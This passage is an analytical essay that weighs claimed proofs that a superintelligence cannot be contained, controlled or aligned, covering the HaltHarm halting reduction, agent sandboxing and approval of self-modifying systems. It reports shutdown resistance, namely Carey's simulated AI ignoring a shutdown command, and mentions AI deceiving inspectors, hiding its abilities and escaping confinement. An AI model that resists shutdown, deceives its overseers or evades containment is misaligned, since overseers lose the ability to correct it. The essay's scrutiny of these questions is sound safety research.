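Yampolskiy lists several limits that don't depend on undecidability. The speed of light, quantum noise and gravity restrict how much any physical computer can do. Some tasks also leave little room for improvement. For example, programs have solved checkers and can play it perfectly, so a more intelligent player couldn't do better.

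Yampolskiy also argues that if P differs from NP, as most computer scientists believe, some problems will remain only approximately solvable, and improvements will have to come from better hardware instead of greater intelligence. P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve reasonably quickly, and NP contains those whose solutions an algorithm can check reasonably quickly. His conclusion goes too far, because P and NP classify problems by their hardest cases, and a more intelligent system might find much better methods for the cases that arise in practice.

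The philosopher David Thorstad questions whether self-improving AI would become more intelligent at an accelerating rate. Good ideas may become harder to find as research advances, and a single slow step, such as running experiments or manufacturing chips, can hold up everything else. How serious these obstacles are depends on facts about research and industry that the halting theorem doesn't help establish.

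## The proof that a superintelligence cannot be contained

Alfonseca and colleagues argue that computability theory prevents people from controlling a superintelligence, even if the theory allows one to exist. They released their proof as a preprint in 2016 and published it in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in January 2021.

### The question behind the proof

The argument starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's list of ways to control a superintelligence. Some limit what it can do, for example by cutting it off from the outside world or by shutting it down automatically when it becomes too dangerous. Others try to give it acceptable aims. Bostrom describes how such methods could fail. An AI told to maximise happiness might destroy all life and run fast simulations of happy thoughts instead. A completely isolated AI would be useless, and one that can talk to people might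 manipulate them.

In the published version of the proof, Alfonseca and colleagues imagine that a perfect box already exists, rather than examining these methods one by one. Experts test a superintelligence inside the box to decide whether to let it out, and Alfonseca and colleagues ask whether the experts could be sure of judging correctly that it is harmless. So the theorem is about checking a program before it runs freely, although the paper's title is about containment.

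### The definitions

Alfonseca and colleagues define a superintelligent machine as a programmable machine with a program R that can simulate a universal machine. The machine receives the state of the world as an input D and acts on the world according to the output R(D). This definition doesn't require intelligence. An office computer with a camera and a printer would satisfy it if its memory were unlimited.

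Such a machine is containable if some control strategy prevents it from acting on the world when there is reason to predict that R(D) will harm humans, and allows it to act otherwise. The paper turns this into two functions:

- Harm(R, D) outputs "true" if running R on D would harm humans, and "false" if it would not.
- Control(R, D) uses Harm. It blocks the run if Harm outputs "true" and allows it if Harm outputs "false".

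The functions are stricter than the definition, because Harm has to be right every time. A strategy could meet the definition by acting on every available reason to predict harm, even if it missed some harm that nobody had reason to predict.

Alfonseca and colleagues also say that Harm must work by simulating R(D) in isolation, because the check itself must not hurt anyone. This doesn't follow, since a checker could read the code, and if the code contains no instruction that affects the outside world, the checker doesn't need to simulate anything. The theorem doesn't rely on this claim, because it covers every possible algorithm for Harm.

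### Theorem 1

The proof uses a program called HaltHarm. Its input is a pair (T, I), where T is any program and I is an input for T. HaltHarm runs T on I, then runs HarmHumans(), a procedure that harms humans and finishes in finite time.

T runs in isolation and can't harm anyone by itself, so HaltHarm harms humans if and only if T halts on I. An algorithm that computed Harm for every program and input would therefore solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist.

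This argument repeats the reduction from halting to printing a symbol, and it is valid. It proves slightly more than Alfonseca and colleagues claim. HaltHarm is one fixed program and only its input varies, so even a checker designed for HaltHarm alone would fail on some inputs.

### From all programs to a superintelligence

Assumption 2 is supposed to connect Theorem 1 to superintelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that R and the state of the world are arbitrarily complex, so R must be able to simulate a universal machine, and D includes every input that a universal machine can run. They also assume that R's programming language contains the operation HarmHumans(). They conclude that, for their purpose, the superintelligence is "a (possibly identical) super-set of the Turing machines". Their Corollary 3 is that the containment problem is incomputable.

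But a machine can meet Assumption 2 and still be easy to contain. For example, a machine could read a program and an input from D, run the program in isolation, turn on a green lamp if the program finishes, and then stop. It can simulate a universal machine, it accepts every input, and its programming language includes HarmHumans(). It never uses that operation, so the strategy "always let it run" contains it perfectly.

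HaltHarm is undecidable because whether it does harm depends on how an arbitrary computation turns out. Being able to run arbitrary computations isn't enough to make a system's behavior undecidable in this way. To support their assumption, Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a disciplined man with paper, pencil and rubber "is in effect a universal machine". By their reasoning, no literate person could be contained either, yet prisons hold people without predicting everything they would do outside.

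Alfonseca and colleagues say Corollary 3 means that no single algorithm can solve every instance of the containment problem. This is true, but much weaker than the claim in the paper's title, because it allows each superintelligence to be controlled by a strategy specific to it.

### Allowing every harmless run

The proof also needs Control to allow every run that is not harmful. Without this requirement, a strategy that blocked everything would succeed, though it would be useless. Some useful strategies would also succeed by allowing only the runs that somebody has shown to be harmless.

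For example, suppose T searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, so that HaltHarm is harmless only if the conjecture is true. A sensible operator would refuse to run it. But if the conjecture is true, the operator has blocked a harmless run, which counts as a failure of containment under the definition, although few people would call it one.

### Harm as a labelled instruction

In the proof, all harm comes from one labelled operation, HarmHumans(). This makes the theorem more striking, because Harm is undecidable even when nobody has to define or recognise harm. But it also makes HaltHarm easy to control. An operator could run it and cut the power as soon as it reached that operation. This would prevent all harm without interrupting any harmless run, and would require no prediction.

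Real harm has no such label. A recipe for a chemical may be deadly only in the hands of certain readers, and an AI could do damage through a long series of actions that each look safe. Controlling a real superintelligence could therefore be much harder than controlling HaltHarm, but for reasons the proof doesn't cover.

### Small error rates and everyday software

Alfonseca and colleagues added a concession to the published version of their paper that was not in the preprint. They note that researchers have made progress on other incomputable problems, such as verifying source code, by accepting approximate solutions. With this approach, people would at best face "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" when deciding whether a machine is harmful. The preprint's abstract called "such containment" impossible in principle, but the published abstract says this only of "total containment".

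Even this concession is too pessimistic in one respect, since a checker that may decline to answer can avoid false approvals completely.

A small error rate may also be less reassuring than it sounds. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026) tested leading language models on tasks from a software verification competition. The models predicted whether programs stop almost as well as specialised analysis tools, but they were much worse at writing valid proofs, and their performance declined as the code got longer. A predictor with a good average record could still be wrong about the one program that matters, especially if somebody wrote that program to deceive it.

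Alfonseca and colleagues also acknowledge that people safely use unverified software all the time. Nobody can prove that opening an app on a phone won't start a chain of events that transmits missile launch codes. People use their phones anyway, confident that they are not in one of the "troublesome cases".

Alfonseca and colleagues write that it is "not obvious" whether the same practical safety would extend to a superintelligence, because systems that learn can adapt, which makes it harder to make assumptions about their eventual behaviour. They admit that computability theory can't answer this. Their doubt is reasonable, but it would be just as reasonable if the halting problem were decidable. People trust phones because they have long experience with software that mostly doesn't look for ways around its restrictions. They would have no such experience with the first superintelligence,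 and it might be very good at looking for ways around its own.

### Formal verification and busy beavers

Alfonseca and colleagues reject the idea of avoiding the problem by building a superintelligence that people can verify. They say that formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that software behaves as intended, works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those for train scheduling. A superintelligence would be written in a language that can express any program, and its input would be the state of the world, read through powerful sensors. They consider this unavoidable if machines are to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change.

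But the language doesn't determine how hard a particular program is to verify, and neither does unlimited input from the world. Engineers can prove that a thermostat will only ever turn the heating on or off, whatever sequence of temperatures it receives. Verifying a system that can help to end poverty would be far harder, and might be impossible in practice, but Alfonseca and colleagues don't derive this from their theorem.

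Alfonseca and colleagues instead offer a comparison with busy beavers, which here means the machines that write the most symbols before halting among all those with the same number of states. When they wrote their paper, nobody had settled the five-state case. About 40 five-state machines seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. AI systems are far more complicated than these machines, so the researchers think it reasonable to assume that checking a superintelligence for harm is harder than recognising a busy beaver.

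Volunteers have since settled the five-state case, but the comparison was weak anyway, because a machine's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to analyse. A machine with a million states that moves one square at each step and then halts is easy to understand, while no one has yet worked out whether some six-state machines halt. Recognising a busy beaver also requires comparing it with every other machine of the same size, whereas a safety check concerns only one machine.

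### Whether people could recognise a superintelligence

Alfonseca and colleagues also conclude that "we may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived". They treat superintelligence as a non-trivial property of programs, and by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program has such a property.

Rice's theorem probably does not apply here, because it covers only properties of what a program computes. Two programs may give the same answers, one within a second and the other after a billion years, but only the fast one would count as superintelligent in any useful sense.

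Even if the theorem did apply, it would rule out only a test that works on every program. Rice's theorem also implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it plays chess well. People still noticed when chess programs began to beat world champions, because they watched the games. A superintelligence that hid its abilities would be harder to notice, but the difficulty would come from its deception rather than from the theorem.

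### The response from Cambridge

CSER published its response on 25 February 2021, after many popular summaries had presented the paper as a refutation of safe AI. CSER points out that the core of the argument goes back to Rice's work in 1953. Similar reasoning, it adds, would seem to make all programs unpredictable, although a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is quite predictable. Engineers study particular programs, which they can write to be easier to check, so they don't need a method that works for all programs. Researchers have verified, for example, that an operating system was correctly implemented.

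CSER recognises that Alfonseca and colleagues use Assumption 2 to get around this objection. It replies that an AI could be "engineered to not execute arbitrary subroutines" and wouldn't need to run them to surpass people at all the tasks they routinely face. A superintelligence would presumably choose subroutines that were likely to finish and to help with its problem. People with pencil and paper could also carry out any program, but they have reasons for the ones they choose, so it would be odd to call them unpredictable in principle.

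The response refutes the claim that the halting problem makes safe superintelligence impossible. It still describes the unintended consequences of complex programs as a great potential source of risk, and it doesn't claim that AI will be easy to predict in practice.

Two of its points need qualification, however. It emphasises particular programs, but HaltHarm is a particular program, and which inputs make it harmful is still undecidable. It also states that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort, but nobody designed the difficult six-state machines to be difficult. People found them by going through all the machines of that size. Engineers can still avoid such programs by choosing designs that they know how to analyse.

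### Whether builders would choose a program they can check

Roman Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) accepts much of CSER's position. He writes that Alfonseca and colleagues prove their result "but only for arbitrary programs", and he agrees that in theory people can design a particular AI with the safety properties they want. He quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said that if the task were to work out how to control a given highly intelligent machine, "we would be toast", but that fortunately this is not the task.

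Yampolskiy thinks that in practice people will have to deal with an arbitrary AI. He observes that a leading machine learning conference may have 10,000 participants, while a safety workshop there has at most about 100. From this he infers a 1% chance that safety-minded researchers will create an early general AI. If they were ten times as productive as everyone else, the chance would rise to about 9%. He concludes that the chance of having to deal with an arbitrary AI is 91%.

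Conference attendance is a poor measure of who will build such a system. Moreover, Rice's theorem covers all programs, including those that somebody constructs to defeat a checker, and a program written without regard for safety isn't arbitrary in that sense. A careless company would choose a program because it performed well. It might be dangerous, but Rice's theorem gives no reason to think a good checker would misjudge it.

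A better reason for pessimism is that developers train neural networks instead of writing them line by line. This gives even developers who care about safety far less opportunity to choose a design they can analyse.

### Agents that write and run code

Developers have also largely ignored the option of building AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. Many current systems are agents, language models that carry out tasks by using other software. *Sandlock* (2026), which presents a tool for confining such agents, notes that a single task may run newly generated code and other untrusted programs dozens of times a minute, and describes the agents' behaviour as "generated, not known in advance". The research agent in *Infinity Machine* (2026) edits parts of the software that connects it to its tools. AI systems can therefore now commonly run any program, within limits on time and memory.

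In *SoK*, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) restate the HaltHarm proof for these systems. Their agent has instructions to simulate a machine M on an input w and to perform a forbidden deletion if and only if M halts. So no verifier can decide, for every agent, whether it will respect its permissions. CSER could again reply that engineers only need to judge a particular agent.

Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove a result that this reply doesn't cover. In their model, a fixed language model repeatedly chooses a program and an input, a computer runs the program, and the output becomes part of what the language model reads next. The agent is unsafe on an input if it ever requests a dangerous program. They describe an agent that they call a relay:

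1. The relay receives an input x and asks the computer to run a harmless tool p on x.
2. If p finishes, the relay requests a dangerous program q.
3. It then stops.

Suppose p is an interpreter, which runs the program described by x. The relay is then unsafe on x exactly when that program halts. So no algorithm can decide which inputs are unsafe, and none can list all the safe ones.

The relay is a single, fixed agent, but it is also a new form of HaltHarm, because it is designed to do harm whenever the tool finishes. Franco and Gershenson overgeneralize when they say that any agent "naturally inherits the halting problem of the tools it is using". For example, an agent that ran the same tool and then stopped would be safe on every input. They acknowledge in their conclusion that they haven't shown that safe agents are impossible.

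An obedient agent could behave like a relay, even though nobody would build a relay for practical use. Suppose an agent can run code, has access to a company's backups and follows every instruction. A user tells it to run a certain program and delete the backups when the program finishes. If the program has no time limit, no algorithm can decide for every such program whether the backups will survive. A general agent can therefore recreate the situation in the proof without its designers intending it.

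An agent that always refused to delete the backups would not have this problem, even if it could run the same programs. An operator could also reject the instruction without finding out whether the program would finish. The halting problem is an obstacle only if the operator must accept the instruction whenever the program would run forever.

Franco and Gershenson also show that restricting an agent to approved tools may not be enough. If one of the tools is an interpreter, the agent can pass it a dangerous program as data without requesting a forbidden tool. CSER's proposal would therefore require taking interpreters away from agents or limiting what the interpreters can run, which would make agents much less useful.

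Another possibility is to check each program that an agent writes before it runs. Even if the agent is one particular system, the checker has to handle an endless variety of programs. Pérez-Acle showed that no checkable set of rules can approve every safe program and no unsafe one. For any sound set of rules, one safe program that the rules fail to approve searches for a proof that they do approve it, and does something forbidden only if it finds one. This program is much like the one that Panigrahy and Sharan's safety checker can't approve. Rejecting it is no loss, since it does no useful work, and Pérez-Acle doesn't consider this kind of checking hopeless.

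Checking is harder in one way in Franco and Gershenson's model, because harm has no label and a program counts as dangerous if it computes the same thing as a known dangerous program. By Rice's theorem, no filter can block every such program without also blocking others. But a program has to affect the world to hurt anyone, and engineers can restrict its effects without classifying it. *Infinity Machine* calls for "containment that does not rely on the model's cooperation". Its agents run in isolated environments, without network access by default, and can't read the credentials or the code that grades their work.

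Such measures can still fail. In *Infinity Machine*, two of the programs that checked the agents' work remained exploitable for a full round before the developers fixed them. Isolation also does little to protect people from harmful advice they choose to follow. *Sandlock* assumes that the core of the operating system has no exploitable flaws, and a superintelligence might be very good at finding one.

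## Claims that alignment and control are mathematically impossible

Confining an AI matters less if it has no inclination to do harm, or if people can correct it when it goes wrong. But some researchers argue that mathematics also rules out control in general and alignment, which means making an AI's behaviour match human intentions or values. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has pointed out that "impossible" can mean either that a proof from stated axioms exists or "I can't see any way to do that". In *On Controllability of AI*, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, quotes this distinction and tries to prove impossibility in the first sense.

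### The order "Disobey!"

Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control, using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop:

- Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway.
- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place.
- Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop.
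- Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order, and takes the passenger to the gym because exercise would be good for them.

Yampolskiy's proof concerns explicit control. If somebody gives an AI the order "Disobey!", the AI violates the order whether it obeys or disobeys. Yampolskiy concludes that the AI is therefore not under control. He compares the order to Gödel's unprovable sentence.

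The argument shows that no system can carry out every order if some orders contradict themselves, but no person can either. An AI that pointed out the contradiction and waited for another order would cause its operators no trouble. The comparison with Gödel is also loose, because Gödel's sentence concerns provability and doesn't contradict itself. The sentence is true if the formal system is consistent.

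Yampolskiy later accepted much of this. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) list the proof as holding "under degenerate conditions". They note that it refutes only explicit control, and that it applies equally to humans and even to self-control. Few people want explicit control of a superintelligence, and Yampolskiy himself calls it naive to want a machine that follows orders precisely, since orders can be ambiguous or malicious.

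Yampolskiy has a different argument against delegated control. Yudkowsky once proposed that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Yampolskiy replies that such an AI would serve an imaginary future humanity, whose values might differ so much from ours that people alive today would be neither safe nor in control. He concludes that "Humanity is either protected or respected, but not both," and treats the other two kinds of control as compromises that trade safety for control.

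This part is not a proof, since it relies on the claim that a superintelligent adviser must have different values from ours because one with the same values would be of little use. An adviser that shares our values can still be useful if it knows things we don't, as a ship's navigator is useful to a captain who wants to reach the same port.

Obedience does conflict with safety when the person giving orders is malicious. An AI under everyone's control would have to obey murderers. Everyday systems deal with this by limiting who can order what. A bank's computer, for example, lets customers move only their own money. Setting such limits for a superintelligence would be much harder, but the difficulty is largely political.

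Yampolskiy also quotes an argument that nobody can control all advanced AI systems at once. Even if engineers prove that one AI is safe, somebody could copy the program, remove its safeguards and distribute the result. This is a serious problem, but it concerns security and law rather than mathematics, and the argument even assumes that a safe AI can exist.

### Predicting actions and predicting results

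Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, gives a short proof by contradiction that people can't predict exactly what a superintelligence will do:

1. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. The person could then make the same decisions.
3. The person would therefore be as intelligent as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence.

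The proof doesn't use computability theory. It works best for games like chess, where a person who could predict a champion program's every move in time to use it could play just as well. It works less well if the person predicts the moves by running a copy of the program, since that takes no skill at chess. It also works less well if prediction is slow, since a person who needed a year to predict a decision that the AI made in a second would not be its equal.

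Yampolskiy says the result rules out only precise and consistent prediction of specific actions, and that statistical predictions can still be better than chance. The developers of the chess computer Deep Blue didn't know which moves it would make, but they correctly expected it to try to win. He still concludes that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible. That doesn't follow, because safety depends on what the actions cause. If chess software rejects illegal moves, anyone can predict that the next move will be legal without knowing which move it will be.

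### The regress of verifiers

Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, argues that we can't trust a proof more than we trust its checker. The checker needs a checker too, and so on without end. In practice the chain usually ends with a human, whose mind nobody can verify. So people never reach certainty, only a rising probability of being right. Yampolskiy extends this argument to AI, reasoning that an AI can be a checker and no checker can be fully verified.

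The regress applies to all knowledge and would still exist if the halting problem were decidable. Yampolskiy applies it to his own paper, writing that its argument "is certainly not guaranteed to be correct, but probably is". He also says that probabilistic methods should provide "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for".

If three checkers each miss a given error 1% of the time, and their failures are independent, all three will miss it one time in a million. Real checkers often miss the same errors, so additional checks usually help less than this. But if several independent checks confirmed a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the fact that each checker would itself need checking would be no particular reason to doubt the proof.

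*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) is mainly about self-modification, but it also turns the regress into a theorem by assuming that only a general AI could adequately supervise another. This assumption is doubtful for at least one kind of supervision, since a simple proof checker can check proofs that only a far more capable system could find.

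Yampolskiy also suggests that capability and control may be like position and momentum in quantum mechanics, where the more precisely one is known, the less precisely the other can be. Physicists derived that trade-off from quantum theory. Yampolskiy offers no such derivation for his, although it is plausible that more capable systems are harder to control.

### Whether partial control is enough

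Yampolskiy argues that even if these arguments rule out only perfect control, imperfect control would not be enough. In *On Controllability of AI*, he writes that "there is no such thing as partial safety" when humanity's existence is at stake. According to *Why They Disagree* (2025), which analyses an interview with him, he reasons that people can recover from a cyberattack and try again, but not from extinction. He thinks keeping AI safe permanently would be like writing the most complex software ever made without a single bug, and keeping it that way for a hundred years or more. He compares this to building a perpetual motion machine.

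This argument about risk is more persuasive than the one about "Disobey!" because it doesn't depend on an odd definition of control. But it doesn't show that partial safety is worthless. Even though a catastrophe either happens or doesn't, reducing its probability makes a large difference. If the chance of a catastrophe were 1% every year, the chance of getting through a century without one would be about 37%. If the yearly chance were 0.01%, it would be about 99%.

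The lack of a permanent guarantee also does not make an eventual catastrophe certain. If the annual risk began at 1% and halved every year, the total risk over all time would stay below 2%. Whether the risk would fall like this depends on how safety methods improve compared with the systems they have to control.

The standard of zero bugs is also too strict, since most bugs can't kill anyone. Yampolskiy could answer that a hostile superintelligence would search for the few dangerous ones, so a low average rate would offer little protection. That is a good reason to want very reliable safeguards, but it doesn't make safe AI comparable to perpetual motion, which known laws of physics forbid.

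Brcic and Yampolskiy themselves write that "probabilistic guarantees are attainable". They ask how strong a guarantee would be enough, and compare the problem to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite stake outweighs any finite loss. But no course of action is guaranteed to be safe, including never building advanced AI, because such an AI might have prevented some other disaster.

### Limits that have nothing to do with undecidability

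The survey by Brcic and Yampolskiy covers dozens of impossibility results and marks which have been proved. It groups the work of Gödel, Turing and Rice under the limits of deduction. The other four groups concern causes that observers can't tell apart, learning from limited evidence, trade-offs between goals, and problems that would take too much time or memory. The deductive results rule out complete guarantees, but some of the others are closer to the practical difficulties of alignment.

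A paper by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann examines how to infer what people want from what they do. Someone who loses at chess may have wanted to win and played badly, or may have wanted to lose and played well. Both explanations fit the behaviour, and a general preference for simple explanations isn't enough to decide between them. An AI that learns human values from behaviour therefore needs further assumptions about how people make decisions. We make such assumptions about each other all the time, for example that people who pull their hand away from a hot stove dislike being burned, but it is difficult to give an AI assumptions that are accurate enough.

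Brcic and Yampolskiy also sketch a proof of their own that an inspector can't tell which explanation of an AI's decision is true without a complete record of the AI's computation, or something equivalent. Many explanations fit what the inspector has seen, so an AI that wants approval for a harmful decision can choose one that makes the decision look benevolent. The more the AI knows about the inspector, the better it can choose. This is a problem only if the AI is dishonest, but inspectors most need to catch dishonest systems.

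Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, combines several kinds of limit into one argument. Haider defines complete control as the ability to predict all of an AI's actions and to ensure that it meets safety requirements in every possible scenario. Five constraints are supposed to make this unattainable:

- Incompleteness: some orders, such as "Disobey!", contradict themselves, which Haider links to Gödel's incompleteness theorem.
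- Indeterminacy: facts alone don't determine values, and no set of rules captures all of morality.
- Incorrigibility: an AI may resist attempts to shut it down or change its goals.
- Unverifiability: by Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system can't in general prove its own soundness.
- Incomputability: no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will do harm.

The arguments from indeterminacy and incorrigibility aren't based on theorems about proof or computation. Haider's example of indeterminacy is whether a self-driving car should swerve into a barrier to save pedestrians. Moral philosophers disagree about this, but engineers can make the car stop at red lights without settling it.

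The evidence for incorrigibility comes from particular designs. In a simulation by Ryan Carey, an AI ignored a shutdown command because its reward function gave it too little incentive to comply. Nate Soares and colleagues studied an AI that is indifferent to being shut down. Such an AI won't resist shutdown, but it also won't use resources to keep its off switch working. These failures are important and may be hard to avoid, but they don't show that every possible design must fail.

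Haider's definition also makes the conclusion easy to reach. By this standard, nobody had complete control of Deep Blue, because its developers couldn't predict its moves. Haider's practical advice, which is more moderate, is to give up on perfect control, accept a small error rate, and focus on monitoring, human oversight and reducing risk.

### An agent that simulates a Turing machine

Alberto Hernández-Espinosa, Felipe Abrahão, Olaf Witkowski and Hector Zenil claim "a mathematical proof of the inevitability of misalignment" in the abstract of *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, published in *PNAS Nexus* in April 2026. In an earlier preprint, *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025), Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues called full alignment "a mathematical impossibility from Turing-complete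 systems", meaning systems that can run any program.

The supplement to the published paper contains a proof about whether an agent's behaviour settles down. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, in *Supplementary Information of Neurodivergent Influenceability in Agentic AI*, say that an agent converges if its output for each input becomes stable as the agent trains or adapts. The proof goes like this:

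1. Take any Turing machine M and any input x.
2. Build an agent that simulates M running on x.
3. If the simulation halts, the agent's outputs settle on a constant value.
4. If the simulation never halts, the outputs keep changing forever.
5. The agent therefore converges exactly when M halts on x, so an algorithm that could tell whether every such agent converges would solve the halting problem.

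This reduction is valid. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues then conclude that convergence is undecidable for this agent and "by extension, any LLM [large language model] AI agent". On one reading, this means that no single method decides convergence for all such agents, which is true provided that language model agents can carry out the construction in step 2.

A single yes-no question can't be undecidable, so the claim is false if it means that the question is undecidable for each agent separately. For some agents the answer is obvious. If a language model has finished training, keeps no memory between conversations and makes no random choices, it always gives the same output for the same input, so it has already converged.

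Convergence is also different from alignment, since an agent could settle permanently on giving instructions for making poison, while another could remain helpful forever and still change its answers as the news changes. One could repair the proof by making the agent do something harmful when M halts, but this would give the same theorem that Alfonseca and colleagues prove with their HaltHarm program.

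Even a repaired proof that alignment is undecidable could not show that misalignment is inevitable. If every AI in some class were misaligned, a program that always outputs "misaligned" would be correct about all of them, so alignment would be decidable for that class. Any class for which alignment is undecidable must therefore contain both aligned and misaligned systems, though no single algorithm could classify all of them correctly.

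Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues add that steering an AI is impossible for the same reason that predicting it is. But we could change the agent in their proof so that it stops its simulation after a million steps and outputs 0 from then on. The new agent converges whether or not M halts, so we don't need to find out which. People often make a system's behaviour predictable by changing the system in this way instead of getting better at predicting it.

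The supplement also uses Gödel's theorems to argue that an AI able to run any program will behave unpredictably, because it will encounter true statements that its formal framework can't prove and will have to fall back on rules of thumb or outside data. On this argument, any system that people add to constrain the AI is incomplete too. But a program that outputs "unknown" whenever it fails to find a proof within a minute would encounter such statements constantly and still behave predictably. And a rule that blocks every payment above £100 works without a complete theory of arithmetic.

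King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* presents the result as ruling out "perfect guaranteed alignment". This is weaker than claiming that misalignment is inevitable, since an AI can be aligned even if nobody can guarantee it.

### Many competing agents

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues consider misalignment inevitable, so they propose to make use of it. They want varied AI agents to compete and cooperate without a central authority, because that authority would itself be just another agent. The agents closest to human interests could then work together to prevent any single agent from dominating. In their experiments, openly available language models behaved more diversely than proprietary ones.

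The proposal doesn't follow from the theorem. A group of programs that exchange messages can run as one larger program, so the halting problem applies to the group just as it does to each member. If undecidability made a single agent uncontrollable, it would make the group uncontrollable too.

The supplement gives a separate reason for diversity. If the agents are independent and have "orthogonal objectives" (unrelated goals), the probability that all of them become harmful falls exponentially as their number grows. If each of ten such agents has a 10% chance of becoming harmful, the chance that all ten do is one in ten billion, but the chance that at least one does is about 65%. The 65% figure is the relevant one unless the other agents can reliably stop a harmful agent before it causes a catastrophe.

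The assumption of independence is doubtful as well. Companies train their models on much of the same text and with similar methods, so the models may share faults. Unrelated goals don't ensure independence either. An agent whose goal is to acquire all the world's copper and one whose goal is to acquire all its fresh water would both be dangerous to people. Competition between AI systems might still make them safer, as competition between branches of government can protect citizens, but we would have to find out whether it does from experience and experiments.

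### Predicting one's own decisions

Philosophical arguments can be aimed at a single system, which the halting problem doesn't reach. In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that Alfonseca and colleagues' result is too general to rule out safe AI. They then offer an argument of their own, based on the nature of deliberation:

1. No intelligent system can know for certain how its deliberation will end before it has deliberated.
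2. If an algorithm could predict whether a sufficiently intelligent system is safe, the system could run the algorithm on itself. It would then know for certain how some of its deliberations will end.
3. So there is no such algorithm.

The first premise rests on the intuition that weighing reasons has no shortcut. Someone with complete knowledge of your brain might be able to predict whether you will choose pasta or ratatouille for dinner, but Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this would take far more computation than the choice itself. The second premise rests on the assumption that a safety-prediction algorithm must be simpler than the system it judges, so that the system can easily use it.

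The first premise is too strong. A person choosing between two vegetarian dishes can know that dinner will be vegetarian before knowing which dish it will be. Likewise, an AI might know that every plan it can carry out is harmless before choosing one. So a prediction that an AI is safe doesn't need to replace its deliberation.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would probably reply that a superintelligence will also deliberate about harmful plans. But if somebody proved that its reasoning will always reject such plans, the AI could read the proof and learn the outcome in advance. Accepting the first premise therefore means assuming that no such proof is possible, which is most of what the argument was supposed to establish. They acknowledge that they can't derive the premise from anything more basic.

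They also accept that the argument doesn't rule out probabilistic predictions, since people can often predict their own choices with high confidence, for example that they won't have ice cream for dinner. They respond with the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970. As they present it, a system can control another only if it has the same structure, so anything able to control a superintelligence would be just as dangerous. But Brcic and Yampolskiy point out that the theorem concerns optimal control, and that a regulator can be good enough without being optimal. For example, a fence can keep cows in a field without containing a model of a cow.

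A related argument is that a system can falsify any prediction it learns about itself by doing the opposite, just as the program Q defeats a halting-checker. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) applies this to a proposed new AI that consults the program deciding whether to accept it. The new AI behaves well if the program rejects it and badly if the program accepts it.

No predictor can be right about every system that has access to its predictions, because a system could read a prediction and do the opposite. This limit doesn't apply if the prediction is kept secret from the system, although a superintelligence might work out what it is. It also doesn't apply to a system that isn't trying to make the prediction false. For example, an AI that reads "you will never harm anyone" can make the prediction true by never harming anyone.

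Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that their argument shouldn't discourage work on AI safety, because it relies on intuitions that may be mistaken. But if the argument is right, they think researchers should concentrate on preventing anyone from building AI with human-level general intelligence. That would require a way to tell dangerous research from harmless research, and enough international cooperation to stop the dangerous kind.

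### Rice's theorem and physical side effects

Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen argue that no method could control a self-sufficient AI well enough to prevent human extinction. Landry appeals to Rice's theorem, but that theorem rules out only a method that judges every program correctly. Their main argument is about the physical world and would be no weaker without the theorem.

To keep its effects in line with its goals, an AI has to observe the world, predict what its actions will do, and correct mistakes. But each piece of its hardware has countless tiny side effects, and monitoring them takes more hardware, which has side effects of its own. Landry and Ellen think that some of the uncorrected effects will help the hardware survive and spread, and that these will become more common through a kind of natural selection. Machines can use temperatures, pressures and chemicals that would kill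 people, so the environment would gradually become uninhabitable. Landry estimates this would take less than 500 years.

No controller can keep track of everything, but controllers rarely need to. A refrigerator keeps food cold without tracking any individual molecule. Ellen recognises that the question is whether people or AI systems can achieve as much control as they need. An AI that cared about people would have a strong reason to watch for rising temperatures or spreading poisons and to reverse them early. Whether it could do this faster than the harmful effects accumulated is a question for engineering and biology.

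## Whether a self-modifying system can be shown to stay safe

Engineers might prove that an AI is safe before they release it, but that proof won't cover a new program the AI creates by rewriting itself or building a successor. Someone then has to approve the new program. If the AI works faster than people can follow, it may have to do this itself.

### Löb's theorem

A result that Martin Löb published in 1955 makes this kind of self-approval difficult. It concerns any formal system F that meets the conditions of Gödel's second theorem. Löb's theorem states that if F proves "if F proves P, then P", F also proves P. One derivation goes like this:

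1. Suppose F proves "if F proves P, then P".
2. Let F* be F with "not P" as an extra axiom. From this axiom and step 1, F* proves that F does not prove P.
3. If F* were inconsistent, F could refute "not P" and would therefore prove P. F* can follow this reasoning too, so from step 2 it concludes that F* is consistent.
4. F* has now proved its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent.
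5. F can therefore refute "not P", which means that F proves P.

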